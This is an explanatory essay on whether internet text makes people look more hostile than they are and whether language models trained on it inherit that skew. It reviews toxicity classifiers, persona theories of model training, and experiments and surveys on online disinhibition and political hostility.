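# Whether online records misrepresent people, and what that does to AI systems trained on them

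## The argument, and the steps from a person to a training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text that people have written, much of it from the internet. Online activity leaves records called digital traces, such as posts, comments, searches and purchases. These records weren't collected to represent humanity, and some people, acts and kinds of talk are more likely to be recorded than others, which statisticians call a selection effect. Several writers suspect that this effect makes people look more hostile in the record than they are, and that models learn the error.

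The historian Ada Palmer and the security technologist Bruce Schneier made this case in an essay in The Guardian on April 14, 2026, which also appears on Schneier on Security as *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*. They point out that models learn from writing and from the scripted speech of films and television, but have almost no access to unscripted conversation, which is most of the language that people produce. They add that people are more vicious in posts and chats than face to face, an effect that psychologists call online disinhibition, so models learn about people from the setting where they are cruelest. A flame war also stays online permanently, but if the same two people later make up over the telephone, their conversation leaves no text for models to learn from.

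Palmer and Schneier support the point with parallels from history. Norse sagas gave later readers the impression of a culture made up mostly of Viking warriors, because poets rarely described the farming majority. Chivalric romances focused on kings and courts, which obscured the many medieval republics. Palmer and Schneier also say that Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, but that his work contains 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". They give no source for these figures, but if the figures are right, he used the word about 21 times as often as everyone else, and leaving him out would cut its frequency in surviving Latin by two thirds. One prolific author causes this distortion, whereas the sagas are distorted because many poets passed over the same subject.

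Palmer and Schneier also concede that chatbots do not imitate online aggression, but they think it still shapes the answers, even through the chatbots' rigid efforts to avoid it. As stated, this claim is hard to test, because either a rude or a polite chatbot would confirm it. They later make a more useful prediction, that AI might make people seem more quarrelsome than they are. Their argument also has a gap. Spoken quarrels go unrecorded just as spoken apologies do, so the record tilts towards hostility only if people are more likely to quarrel in writing than to reconcile in writing. That is plausible, but Palmer and Schneier do not show it.

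### Five claims that need separate evidence

The argument runs together several claims, and each could be true while the next one fails.

The claim that being online changes how people behave is causal, so it calls for experiments. An experiment could randomly assign people to discuss the same subject either in an anonymous chat or face to face, then compare their behavior. If people behave the same in both settings, or if those who are rude online are also rude in person, the online record may be unpleasant, but it does not misrepresent them.

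Some people also write far more than others. Researchers can establish this by counting posts per account in platform logs, but unequal counts don't by themselves distort the record. If the most prolific tenth of users were exactly as friendly as everyone else, their larger share of posts would not change the overall tone. To show that the record overstates hostility, researchers would also need evidence that heavy writers are more hostile than light writers and silent readers, and silent readers do not appear in a log of posts.

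What people write about also differs from what they do, a gap researchers call reporting bias. Measuring it requires comparing how often people mention an act with how often they do it, as counted from a source outside the record, such as diaries or direct observation. It is unclear whether the gap makes people look better or worse than they are, because people don't post about most of the lifts they give to neighbours or most of the things they are ashamed of.

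Only some of the resulting text reaches training. Moderators delete posts, crawlers (programs that download web pages in bulk) miss private messages, and developers filter what is left. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes methods for reducing harmful content and removing duplicates before training begins. An audit can measure hostility in the text before and after each cut. Palmer and Schneier do not discuss this step. It is the one most likely to weaken their argument, because moderators and filters target the text that worries them.

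Finally, the argument requires that training carry the skew from the text into the model. A clean test is to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in their share of hostility. If the models behave alike, the other four claims matter little in practice, even if they are true.

Because the effects of the steps multiply, the direction of the overall bias is hard to guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one exchange in a hundred is hostile, and that a hostile exchange is ten times as likely as a friendly one to leave public text. Hostile text then makes up about 9% of the record. A filter that deletes only hostile text, and catches nine in ten of those texts, brings the share back to the true 1%. If it catches 99 in 100, the record makes people look less hostile than they are. So even overwhelming evidence that people behave worse online would not be enough, on its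 own, to establish whether the training text makes people look better or worse than they are.

### The rival views

Some writers hold that online records, or at least certain kinds, show people as they are. In *Everybody lies*, Stephens-Davidowitz (2017) called Google searches a "digital truth serum" because people type them alone, with no interviewer to impress. He relies heavily on evidence that surveys are inaccurate. When a survey asked University of Maryland graduates about their college years, fewer than 2% reported a grade average below 2.5, but about 11% had one according to official records. Some 44% said they had donated to the university in the past year, but only about 28% had. He expects searches to show that the world is worse than people thought. On this view, an unflattering record may need no correction.

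Searches are also skewed, however. Stephens-Davidowitz told an interviewer that his own search history would show a hypochondriac who wakes in the night and looks up his health. People search for what troubles them, so the nights he sleeps well would leave no record. Search logs are also not part of the text at issue here, because Google releases them only in aggregated and anonymous form (Social Science Space, 2018), and a crawler therefore cannot collect what individuals typed.

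Crawlers can collect public posts, but the usual suspicion about these is the opposite, that they make people look better than they are. PBS introduced a talk by Stephens-Davidowitz by saying that social media posts often have nothing to do with the real picture. Psychologists have tested this idea. *Facebook Profiles Reflect Actual Personality, Not Self-Idealization* (Back et al., 2010) examined whether profiles display an idealized self or the real one. The researchers saved the profiles of 236 social network users in the United States and Germany, aged 17 to 22, before telling them that the study concerned profiles. Student assistants then read each profile and rated its owner's personality. To measure the owners' actual personalities, the researchers used questionnaires and, in the American sample, reports from four friends. They also asked the owners to describe the person they would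 ideally like to be.

The ratings correlated with actual personality at 0.41 for openness, 0.39 for extraversion and 0.22 for agreeableness, the trait most relevant to hostility. The correlation for neuroticism, 0.13, was not statistically significant. Once Back et al. controlled for actual personality, the ideal self did not help predict the ratings. This counts against the strong version of the flattery view, but correlations only compare people with one another, so they would not change if every profile made its owner look kinder by the same amount. The study also covers only young people's profile pages, where friends can see and correct what they post, so it provides little evidence about threads of anonymous comments.

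The views concern different records, so they conflict less than they seem to. The same person could look anxious in a search history, charming on a profile page and vicious in a comment thread.

### From text to model

The text a model trains on is called its corpus. Software splits the corpus into tokens, each a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across billions or trillions of examples. After each error, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal connections to make the actual next token a little more probable. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, such as the opening of a recipe or half of an argument on a forum.

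Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that a language model is always a model of a particular variety of language, meaning the texts that certain kinds of people produce in certain settings at a certain time. A corpus is a sample of that variety, and it can be a bad one. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, contrasts a corpus of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news and 20% social media posts with a corpus of transcripts of late-night phone calls. These corpora represent different varieties, so a model of the first is not a faulty model of the second. In these terms, Palmer and Schneier's complaint is that everyone treats a model of public writing as a model of people.

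The mathematics shows where the complaint bites. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe human dialogue as a mixture over possible speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here *u* is the next utterance, *c* is the conversation so far, and *z* is the speaker's hidden state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The probability of an utterance is the average of the chances that each kind of speaker would make it, weighted by how likely that kind of speaker is in this context. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards those of the corpus. As Kang and colleagues state, these match the probabilities for people in general only if the corpus is representative, which is the assumption in dispute. A few prolific and angry authors would distort the weights, p(z | c), and disinhibition would change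 what a given person writes.

The bar in the formula means that each probability depends on the context *c*, so a surplus of quarrels in the corpus makes hostility more probable chiefly in contexts where a quarrel could plausibly follow. A base model trained on a million flame wars can still continue a letter of condolence appropriately. The hostile share of a whole corpus is therefore a weaker guide to a model's behaviour than it seems.

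A chatbot has gone through a further stage, post-training. Developers train the base model on selected examples, then reward answers that people prefer and penalise those they do not, until it answers in one consistent manner. How this changes the mix of voices the model learned from its many authors is unsettled. In a theory summarised in *Story Imprinting* (2026), Marks and colleagues (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas (kinds of author or character, each with its own knowledge, tone and values) and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives more weight to the idea that the assistant combines fragments from many speakers, which would let it inherit values that no developer chose, even if its answers are polite.

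### What a toxicity score measures

Nobody can read a whole corpus and count the hostile passages, so researchers use classifiers. For most of the past decade the standard one has been Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page, the service will shut down after December 31, 2026. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

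A score of 0.9 does not mean that a text has a 90% chance of being toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the score against a data set that was half toxic and half not, and no real corpus is split that way. Even if the score were an accurate probability for that data set, a text scoring 0.9 would have only about an 8% chance of being toxic in a corpus where one text in a hundred is toxic. The percentage of a corpus that researchers report as toxic also depends on the cut-off score they choose.

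Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and they list further problems with it. The tool scores a short text without information about who is speaking to whom, and it processes only the first 501 characters. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also misses hatred that relies on hints. Jigsaw retrained the tool without version numbers, and when other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Developers have used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the resulting models, so the grading will probably miss the same things as the filtering. Raw percentages from different studies mostly can't be usefully compared, though comparisons within one study, using one version and one cut-off, can still be informative.

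### What a model might inherit

If the training text makes people look worse than they are, the effect could appear in a model's default speech, in its imitations, or in its predictions about people. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Default speech is what a model writes when a user asks an ordinary question. Developers work on this hardest during post-training, and Palmer and Schneier's concession is about this kind of output. Imitation is what the model can produce on request, such as a furious stranger's reply on a forum. Post-training seems to leave much of this ability in place. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports on directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, which researchers can use to push the model's output towards a trait. In one open model, OLMo-3, these directions were present within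 the first 0.22% of pretraining. Post-training changed how the traits were expressed, but the directions remained largely effective. The study covered only four traits, so it doesn't show how much else survives post-training. A model's skill at imitating cruelty also doesn't imply a low opinion of people, since any competent novelist has the same skill.

Prediction is the least visible of these. If someone asks a chatbot how a colleague will take criticism, or how many strangers would return a lost wallet, the answer can be polite but far too pessimistic. A skewed record could do harm here that no toxicity score would catch, because the text contains nothing rude.

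A wrong prediction can also come from post-training rather than from the corpus. Kang and colleagues compared seven open base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of dialogue, from Reddit threads to people's chats with AI systems. The base models assigned real human replies about the same probability as their own output. The post-trained versions assigned high probability to their own output and markedly lower probability to the human replies. Post-training had moved the models away from how people write, so it, rather than the internet text, may make a chatbot's picture of people too kind. Attributing a chatbot's cynical or charitable picture of people to the online record therefore requires testing the base model as well.

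## Experiments on whether being online makes people behave worse

Palmer and Schneier's claim that models learn about people from the setting where people are cruelest depends on the theory of online disinhibition, which holds that people show less restraint online. The psychologist John Suler gave the standard account in *The Online Disinhibition Effect* (2004), which attributes the effect to at least six factors. The article is a theoretical essay that reports no experiment, so the factors are best read as hypotheses, some of which later researchers have tested.

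### Suler's six factors

The best known factor is anonymity, which Suler calls dissociative anonymity because it lets people detach what they do online from the rest of their lives. Someone who posts under an invented username can insult a stranger without any consequences at work or at home. Invisibility is a separate factor, since even people who know each other can't see each other when they email. A manager who writes a harsh message doesn't see the employee's face fall, so nothing prompts the manager to soften it. Asynchronicity means people don't have to deal with replies at once. The psychotherapist Kali Munro uses the term "emotional hit and run" for posting a furious message and reading the answers days later or never.

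Suler also thinks that people reading a message imagine a voice for the person who wrote it, until the exchange seems to take place inside their own heads. He calls this solipsistic introjection. Many people have told off a boss in their imagination, and a typed argument can feel almost as safe. Another factor, dissociative imagination, is the sense that online life is a game with its own rules. A player who betrays his allies in a fantasy world may feel that he leaves the betrayal behind when he switches off the computer. Lastly, status and authority matter less in text, because nobody can see the dress, body language or surroundings that signal them. A student may contradict a professor on a message board after deferring to the same professor in a seminar.

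According to Suler, this loosening can make people either nastier or kinder. Toxic disinhibition includes rude language, hatred and threats, while benign disinhibition includes confiding fears and wishes and going out of one's way to help strangers. He doesn't estimate which is more common, so his theory alone doesn't predict that online text makes people look worse than they are. He also expected some people to depart only slightly from their offline behavior and others dramatically, depending on their personality.

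Suler argues that the restraint a person shows face to face is as much a part of that person as the anger it holds back. A man who keeps his temper at work but loses it online has shown two real sides of himself. Suler therefore rejects the idea that disinhibition reveals what people are really like, which would make the online record more honest than ordinary life. On this view, hostile posts are good evidence of how people act in comment threads, and they mislead only when someone treats them as evidence of how people act elsewhere.

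The theory of online disinhibition also does not imply that everyone loses self-control online. In *The online disinhibition effect 20 years later* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), a psychologist recalls turning down lawyers for men who had made sexual advances online to someone they believed was an underage girl. The lawyers wanted expert testimony to help them argue that disinhibition had made the men less responsible.

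### Anonymity, visibility and eye contact

The most direct way to test the theory is to have people discuss the same subject by computer and face to face. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) review several such experiments in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*. In 1984 Kiesler and colleagues had people argue over moral dilemmas. Those who argued by computer engaged in more flaming, meaning hostile language such as insults, swearing and threats, than those who met in person. Castellá and colleagues (2000) also found more flaming in text debates than in face-to-face or webcam debates, although it was rare overall. A setting can make a rare behavior several times more common while most conversations remain civil.

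Text conversations differ from face-to-face ones in many ways at once, so these comparisons don't show which of Suler's factors affects behavior. Studies of anonymity have had conflicting results. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak report that Spears and colleagues (2002) found more flaming in anonymous online communication than face to face. But Douglas and McGarty (2001) found that people whose names or addresses were disclosed flamed more than anonymous people.

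Lapidot-Lefler and Barak's own experiment separated anonymity, invisibility and lack of eye contact, which usually go together. They recruited 142 students, half of them women, at two Israeli institutions, and paired them at random with strangers. Each pair used a text chat to agree on a solution to a dilemma, under one of the eight possible combinations of the three factors. Moyer reports in *Eye Contact Quells Online Hostility*, for Scientific American Mind, that one camera showed a side view of the partner's body and another, fixed to the top of the computer, showed the partner's eyes in close-up. Participants could therefore look into the eyes of someone they could not otherwise recognize.

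The researchers expected anonymity to have the strongest effect. They measured flaming with participants' own reports, expert ratings of the transcripts and word counts. When they analyzed these measures together, only eye contact had a significant effect on its own (F = 3.02, p < 0.01). Anonymity mattered only in combination with eye contact (F = 2.09, p < 0.05), and visibility had no significant effect. The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, which helps rule out chance but doesn't measure how large the difference was in practice. Moyer reports that participants were twice as likely to be hostile when they couldn't see their partner's eyes. She doesn't give the underlying rates, so the rise could have been from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

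With only about nine pairs in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of anonymity. It suggests that people are harsher online when they don't have eye contact, as in comment threads. But everyone in the experiment typed, so it didn't measure how behavior in comment threads differs from behavior in face-to-face conversation.

### Whether the same settings make people kinder

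The conditions that produce insults might also lead people to confide in each other and be kind. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2015), in *The benign online disinhibition effect*, tested this with the same three factors and 144 Israeli undergraduates. Each pair of students first decided which of nine fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The partners then imagined that they both needed it and had to agree on which of them should get it.

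People without eye contact talked more about themselves. They used an average of 34.9 first-person expressions, against 27.2 for people with eye contact, and scored 58.6 against 52.6 on an overall measure of self-disclosure. Eye contact explained about 3% of the variation in that score. Overall scores for kindness, which covered helping, complimenting and being pleasant, were about the same, at 10.1 without eye contact and 10.2 with it.

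Even the results on self-disclosure are weak. When the researchers tested all their measures of disclosure together, no factor or combination of factors had a significant effect. They then tested each measure separately, which raises the odds that one will look significant by chance. They report that anonymity and invisibility had a significant combined effect on disclosing emotions, with an F of 3.14, but by the standard test this gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers also gave the participants who were not anonymous fictional names, ages and addresses, so none of them risked embarrassment under a real name.

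Other evidence on disclosure is also mixed. In their 2012 review, Lapidot-Lefler and Barak cite an experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues (2003), in which people were less willing to answer sensitive questions in an online survey that displayed a photograph of the interviewer. Mühlenfeld (2005) found no such difference between video calls and questionnaires without visual contact on subjects such as shoplifting. In *Emotional and interpersonal consequences of self-disclosure in a lived, online interaction*, Bareket-Bojmel and Shahar report two chat experiments with 234 pairs of undergraduates, some of whom revealed secrets they had never told anyone. But the experimenters controlled who disclosed what, so these secrets aren't evidence that chatting online made people more willing to disclose.

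The experimental evidence for toxic disinhibition is modest, and the evidence for benign disinhibition is weaker. However, two strangers bargaining over a kidney are a poor model of a support group, so the lack of extra kindness between them is little evidence of how people behave in support groups.

### Bad moods and bad company

Suler's factors apply to nearly everyone in a comment section, yet some threads stay civil. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) studied two differences between threads, the writer's mood and the tone of the comments already there. They recruited 667 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants knew only that they would take a quiz and then join a discussion.

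The quiz was meant to change participants' moods. Half of them got easy puzzles, such as unscrambling "PAPHY", and the other half got hard ones, such as "DEANYON". The researchers told everyone that the average score was 8 out of 15. People with the easy quiz got 11.2 questions right on average, and people with the hard quiz got 1.9. On a questionnaire, people who had taken the hard quiz reported feeling angrier, more tense and more tired than those who had taken the easy one.

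Everyone then read a short article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton rather than Bernie Sanders, and had to post at least one comment under a randomly assigned username. Half of each group saw a thread that opened with three troll posts, one of which called Clinton a "soon-to-be felon". The other half saw milder comments. The researchers ran eight separate copies of the discussion in each condition, because one bad-tempered participant can spoil a whole thread. Two raters, one of them an author of the paper, labelled the posts without knowing which condition they came from. They counted a post as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke anger.

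| Share of posts that were trolling | Mild opening comments | Troll posts at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Cheng and colleagues swap the 47% and 49% in their text, but their statistical model matches the table, with mood having the slightly larger effect. The hard quiz raised the odds of trolling by 89%, and the troll posts raised them by 68%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the 89% increase in odds corresponds to the rise from 35% to 49%.

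These are large effects for a failed quiz and three comments by strangers. If a few habitual trolls had written all the bad posts, such small changes could hardly have shifted the totals so far, so many ordinary participants must have been susceptible. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often people troll in ordinary life, because the raters' definition of trolling included even an off-topic remark that Ted Cruz might become president. The participants were also paid to comment, and many would probably have said nothing if they had come across the article at home.

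### The same pattern in real comments

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 16.5 million comments posted on CNN.com by about 865,000 users between December 2012 and August 2013. They couldn't assign moods or threads here, so they compared similar users and similar discussions, and counted how often other users had flagged a post as abusive. Because they removed banned users from most of this analysis, it provides little evidence about how much of the hostility comes from a few persistent users, which Kim and colleagues examined in their work on frequent commenters.

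The tone of a thread again made a difference. When the first post in a discussion was flagged, other people's later posts were flagged 3.1% of the time, compared with 1.7% in matched discussions where the first post wasn't flagged. When the first three posts were all flagged, the rate was 7.1%. Some news stories are more inflammatory than others, so the researchers also compared chains of replies beneath the same article. The rate was 9.6% in chains that began with a flagged post and 5.9% in the rest.

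Mood was harder to observe. Users with clean records who had a post flagged in one discussion were about twice as likely to have their next post flagged in an unrelated discussion (4.6% against 2.1%). This could be because a bad mood lingered, or because some of these users were unpleasant people who had not posted much before. Comparing the same users at different hours avoids this problem, but the difference was tiny, with 4.1% of their morning posts flagged and 4.3% of their late-night posts.

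The researchers also built a model to predict which posts would be flagged. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.74 using information about the preceding posts and 0.66 using only the writer's identity. The preceding posts predicted trolling better than the writer's identity did, but the writer mattered too, since 0.66 is well above chance.

A rate of hostility is difficult to estimate from these figures. Users flagged only 3.5% of all comments. To check the flags, raters applied the experiment's definition of trolling to 250 flagged and 250 unflagged posts. Cheng and colleagues report a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.94, and take this to mean that nearly all the flagged posts were trolling and that some trolling wasn't flagged. If so, the raters must have counted almost half of the unflagged posts as trolling, which would make roughly 50% of all comments trolling.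 On the more common reading of those two terms, about a third of the flagged posts weren't trolling and very few of the unflagged ones were, which would make the share roughly 6%. The comparisons between threads are more trustworthy than either estimate.

The log also shows how moderation changes the record. Moderators deleted 79% of flagged posts and 21% of unflagged ones. At those rates, flagged posts fall from 3.5% of everything written to about 1% of what remains, so a crawler that ran after moderation would have collected a much milder discussion than the one that took place.

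### Rules that require real names

If anonymity makes people hostile, rules that take it away should make them more civil. South Korea tried this nationally in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The Constitutional Court struck the requirement down in 2012, noting that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts. Users could still appear under a nickname, so the law made them traceable without identifying them to the people they insulted. It therefore tested only part of what Suler meant by anonymity.

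Cheng and colleagues conclude from Cho and Acquisti's (2013) research on online comments that real-name policies can reduce swearing but may also make people less likely to comment. This complicates any comparison of a newspaper's comment section before and after it ends anonymity, because the same people may have become politer or the rudest may have left. The remaining text would be much the same either way, but only the first explanation supports the claim that anonymity changes how people behave.

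Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) found that commenters on a German petition website who gave their real names were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous. They explain the aggression as an attempt to enforce social norms. People who attack a politician or a company over a perceived wrong think they are in the right, and using a real name adds weight to the attack. But commenters chose whether to give their names, and the most committed may have been more willing to do so. The finding therefore does not show that real names make people aggressive, but it is evidence against the assumption that hostile people always want to stay anonymous.

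China has the most extensive real-name rules of these examples. Its social platforms require users to register with their real details, as Ding, Lin and Chen (2025) explain in *Why individuals with trait anger and revenge motivation are more likely to...*. They surveyed 1,574 pupils at seven schools in Fujian Province about their tempers, their attitudes online and whether they had bullied anyone online in the past three months. Bullying was uncommon, with an average score of 1.05 on a scale from 1 (never) to 4. Worse tempers were associated with more reported bullying among pupils high in toxic disinhibition (β = 0.32, where 0 means no association), but not among those low in it (β = −0.02).

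This survey is correlational. Real-name registration applied to the whole sample, so the survey cannot show how much bullying the rules prevent. At most, it shows that some bullying still happens under them. The measure of disinhibition also overlaps too much with the behavior it is meant to explain. One of its items is "Writing insulting things online is not bullying", so it is unsurprising that pupils who agree with it send more insults.

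### Why a shift in conduct is not yet a difference between people

Syrjämäki, Ilves and colleagues (2024), in *Online disinhibition mediates the relationship between emotion regulation difficulties and uncivil communication*, surveyed 215 English speakers recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. People who had more trouble managing their emotions felt more disinhibited online, and people who felt more disinhibited were more likely to report uncivil behavior. The association remained after the researchers controlled for personality and empathy. But all the answers came from one questionnaire, so this survey, like the previous one, can't establish what caused what. For example, people who have just admitted to posting insults may describe themselves as uninhibited for that reason.

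About 48% of the respondents reported uncivil behavior in the past three months, which included sharing or liking uncivil content as well as posting it. Twenty of these 104 people said they never post. Liking someone else's insult produces no new text for a model to learn from, though it may affect which posts a platform promotes.

The experiments are better evidence of cause, but they compare averages. In Cheng and colleagues' study, different people took the easy and the hard quiz, and nobody observed any of them offline. A rise in the average could mean that gentle people turned nasty, or that people who are already rude in person became ruder while the gentle ones stayed the same. In the second case, people who write hostile posts would be hostile elsewhere too, and the online record would exaggerate rudeness they already had. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how the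 same people behave in both settings, which Bor and Petersen asked about in their surveys.

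## Surveys of people about their conduct online and offline

Surveys that asked the same people how they behave online and offline are the most direct challenge to the idea that the internet makes people worse. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) reports eight studies with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark. Bor and Petersen first confirmed that people see online political discussion as more hostile than face-to-face discussion. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans' average hostility ratings were 0.57 for online discussion and 0.38 for face-to-face discussion, and Danes' were 0.65 and 0.34.

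The usual explanation of online hostility, which Bor and Petersen call the mismatch hypothesis, is that human psychology suits face-to-face conversation and works badly without faces, voices and reputations. They split it into three claims. The change hypothesis is that going online makes otherwise peaceful people hostile. The selection hypothesis is that hostile people prefer online discussion, where they risk less retaliation. The perception hypothesis is that readers take online messages as more hostile than the writers intended. Bor and Petersen's own explanation, the connectivity hypothesis, is that certain people are hostile everywhere, but far more people see their hostility online.

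### Whether the same people are hostile in both places

Bor and Petersen tested the change hypothesis with four surveys that asked people how often they had been hostile in political discussions online and, separately, face to face. The questions covered conduct such as making comments that others could take as offensive or threatening. Answers ranged from "never" to "several times a day", and the researchers converted them to a scale from 0 to 1.

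| Survey | People compared | Average hostility online | Average hostility offline | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First American survey | 1,515 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Danish survey | 954 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Second American survey | 998 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Third American survey | 770 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

These are very high correlations for survey answers, but many people in the early surveys reported no hostility either online or offline, which can raise a correlation. Bor and Petersen therefore added milder conduct to the third American survey, such as making fun of political opponents. Only about a fifth of respondents then reported none of the listed conduct, and the correlation was still 0.84.

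The internet could make everyone more hostile even if online and offline hostility are highly correlated. Suppose five people make 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hostile remarks a month face to face, and 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 online. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the differences between people stay the same, yet the average rises from 2 to 7. The correlation of 0.84 shows that people who are more hostile than others offline tend to be more hostile than others online, but finding out whether people are more hostile online overall requires comparing the averages.

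A regression line separates the two ways in which the average could rise:

online hostility = *a* + *b* × offline hostility

*a* is the online hostility expected of someone who is never hostile offline, so it will be well above zero if peaceful people turn nasty online. If rude people become ruder online, *b* will be above 1. Neither pattern appears in the first American survey, where *a* was 0.006 and *b* was 0.89, or in the third, where they were 0.03 and 0.84. Values of *b* below 1 don't show that hostile people calm down online, because random error in the answers would lower *b* anyway.

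In their online appendix, Bor and Petersen also compare the averages directly. They used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a difference of a chosen size. In all four surveys, the tests ruled out an online increase of about 0.01 or more, which is roughly a seventh of the average in the first survey. So if people answered accurately, the internet is unlikely to have made them much more hostile.

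People might also have given similar answers about both settings to look consistent. In the second and third American surveys, the researchers randomized whether the online or offline questions came first, so they could compare the two groups' first answers. In the second survey, people who began with the online questions reported slightly less hostility than those who began with the offline ones, by 0.048. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant.

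A remaining problem is that the questions asked how often people were hostile overall, not per conversation. In the first American survey, the scores for how often people talked about politics were 0.25 offline and 0.18 online, and the Danish scores were similar. If people insult others as often online as offline, but in fewer conversations, each online conversation is more likely to contain an insult. These scores average answers such as "a few times a month", so dividing one by the other would not give a true rate. The third American survey is less open to this objection because its scores for talking about politics were almost equal, at 0.29 offline and 0.28 online. But it took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and counted video calls as offline discussion.

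### Who joins in, and how readers take it

To test the selection hypothesis, Bor and Petersen used a questionnaire on status-driven risk taking to measure who is likely to be hostile. Status-driven risk taking is the willingness to accept great danger in return for wealth or standing. One item asks whether the respondent would enjoy being famous and powerful even at a high risk of assassination.

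People who scored high on hunger for status were more hostile both online and offline. In the first American survey, moving from the lowest possible score to the highest went with a rise of 0.29 in hostility in both settings. In the third survey, the rises were 0.51 online and 0.52 offline. Bor and Petersen argue that if online hostility came from accidental lapses of self-control, hunger for status should predict hostility less well online than offline.

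Status-driven people also talked about politics more than others did, but they didn't particularly prefer to do so online. In the first American survey and the Danish one, peaceful people discussed politics less online than offline. As a result, a discussion partner was more likely to have an above-median appetite for status online (59% in the United States and 62% in Denmark) than offline (52% and 56%). Such a difference would make online political text somewhat more hostile even if no one became more hostile online. However, it disappeared in the third American survey, where the figures were 62% online and 61% offline.

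To test the perception hypothesis, Bor and Petersen first asked people in the Danish and second American surveys how draining their own political arguments were and how hard to end. Americans rated online and offline arguments equally, and Danes found the offline ones slightly worse. Then, in an experiment, 1,317 Americans imagined hearing or reading hostile comments about subjects such as immigration and abortion, each in a setting such as a dinner party, a town hall meeting, a private chat group or a public forum. Participants found the comments no more offensive when the setting was online.

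However, the experiment is a weak test of the theory. The participants read every comment on a screen, including those supposedly made over dinner, so they never heard a tone of voice or saw a face. According to the theory, misreading happens because these cues are missing, but they were missing in every condition.

In another experiment, Bor and Petersen tested whether hostile people just misjudge tone. They had 1,640 people reply to a Facebook post about immigration and match its tone as closely as they could. On a 100-point scale, the replies were on average 11 points less hostile than the posts, although about a quarter of people wrote something more hostile than the original. Status-driven people matched the tone as well as anyone else. They can evidently control their tone when asked, which fits Bor and Petersen's view that they are hostile on purpose.

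### Why people see more hostility online

If people behave much the same online and offline, something else must explain the bad reputation of online discussion. Bor and Petersen asked the Danish and second American samples how often they saw someone insult them, someone they knew, or a stranger. People reported more of all three online, but the difference was by far the largest for insults to strangers. In Denmark it was 0.21 for strangers, 0.07 for friends and 0.04 for the respondents themselves. The American differences were smaller, at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02 respectively.

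The connectivity hypothesis predicts this. A man who insults immigrants at dinner offends the few people at the table, but thousands can read the same remark on a public page. Bor and Petersen suggest that people would also find offline life hostile if they could hear every private conversation at parties and in bars.

However, a post that many people see does not necessarily appear more often in a training corpus. A crawler that collects each post once gives an insult with a million readers no more weight than one with three. If Bor and Petersen are right about behavior, a complete collection of online political comments could give a fair picture of how people argue about politics, even though users scrolling through the same platform get an unfair one. Repeated copies of popular posts would bring the distortion back, as would a ranking system that learns from clicks. The hypothesis also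 implies that text from political arguments is misleading as a sample of conversation in general.

### The same pattern in thirty countries

*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) extended the research beyond the United States and Denmark, both rich democracies, to 15,202 people in 30 countries on six continents, about 500 per country. In every country, the people who were hostile online were also hostile offline, and they had stronger status-seeking motivations. *Is social media fuelling political polarisation*, an earlier article in The Conversation by members of the team, puts the association between online and offline hostility at β = 0.77, which is strong but a little below the correlations in the first surveys.

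The study also found that people in less democratic and less economically equal countries experience more hostility online. According to *Social media users tend to face more political hostility* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers asked people how often in the previous 30 days they had seen content that ridiculed, cursed at, humiliated or harassed people like them. They compared the answers with each country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index and its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Bor told Dolan that the United States was fairly typical of countries with high inequality. Exploratory analyses suggest that less democratic countries have more status-driven people and more young men, and both groups were more hostile on average.

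Online discussion everywhere involves anonymity and a lack of eye contact, so these can't easily explain why some countries have more of this hostility than others. But they could still raise its level in all 30 countries. Like the correlation between people, the comparison between countries would miss an effect that the internet had on everyone. The comparison is also observational, and the researchers acknowledge that online hostility might itself weaken democracy.

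Dolan reports that the team checked its methods in follow-up experiments with 4,294 Americans. One used a virtual dice game to test whether people were hiding their bad behavior, and the results suggested that they were answering honestly. This supports the American answers, but it can't establish that people were equally frank in the other 29 countries, and admitting to political aggression may feel much riskier in an autocracy.

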